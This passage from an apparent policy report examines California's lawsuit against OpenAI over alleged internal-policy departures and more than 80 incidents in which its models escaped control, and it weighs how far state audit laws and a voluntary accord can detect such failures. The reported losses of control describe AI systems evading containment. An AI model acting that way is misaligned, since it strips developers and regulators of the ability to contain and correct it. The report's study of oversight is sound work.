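The attorney general can also demand documents from an unwilling company. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and other remedies. The complaint rests on "information and belief", and no court has tested its claims.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing its models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. If this is true, staff may have departed from approved procedures, but the complaint's opening paragraphs do not name the policies. The state would need to show what each policy required at the time and whether whoever let the tests continue had the authority to waive it. A reckless decision by someone with that authority might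 still be unlawful, but it would not be an unauthorised departure.

The state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, about three times the 27 incidents the company had reportedly disclosed. An official with legal powers therefore seems to have learned of far more incidents than the public had, though the figure depends on what counts as losing control, and some of the incidents may have been trivial.

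The California Attorney General claims that OpenAI, in response to a subpoena, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This does not prove concealment, because companies often contest how much a subpoena covers and some of what the state wanted may have been legally privileged. But internal discussions of whether to stop a test would be much more useful for detecting departures from approved procedures than messages to outsiders.

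OpenAI replied that every major developer has found the same problem. That may bear on whether the lawsuit is fair, but it does not address the allegations about internal policies or subpoenas. The complaint also has weak points. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but in OpenAI's published chronology, the company's own responders made the connection.

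If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question its staff under oath, neither of which an embedded assessor can do. But a lawsuit starts after the harm, takes a long time, and gives the company's lawyers a reason to control what everyone says. It may also make other developers more reluctant to let assessors write down what they find.

### Audits required by law

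Illinois has the most direct audit requirement. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large developers of advanced models to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section also requires each framework to explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

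Whether this audit could detect departures depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who compares the company's published framework with dated test results and release approvals could find a skipped step, but one who only confirms that the framework has the required headings will learn almost nothing about the company's conduct. The fuller check requires access to internal records, and a company that is paying for the audit may prefer the shorter one. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits would be more reliable if someone other than the developer assigned the auditor and a second team repeated some of the checks.

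California's SB 53 requires AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This regularly gives the state information that developers could otherwise keep secret. But the developers do the assessments and write the summaries themselves, and the Act does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of their misconduct. It would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

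New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies more on published frameworks and safety incident reports than on auditors. An incident report could prompt an audit and give the auditor a date to start from, but only if the developer has noticed the incident. No reporting deadline would have revealed Anthropic's January incident sooner.

The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI describes its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. Because the accord is voluntary, OpenAI's assessors get their access from their contracts, and nobody could go to court to enforce the accord if the company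 narrowed that access or let the contracts lapse.
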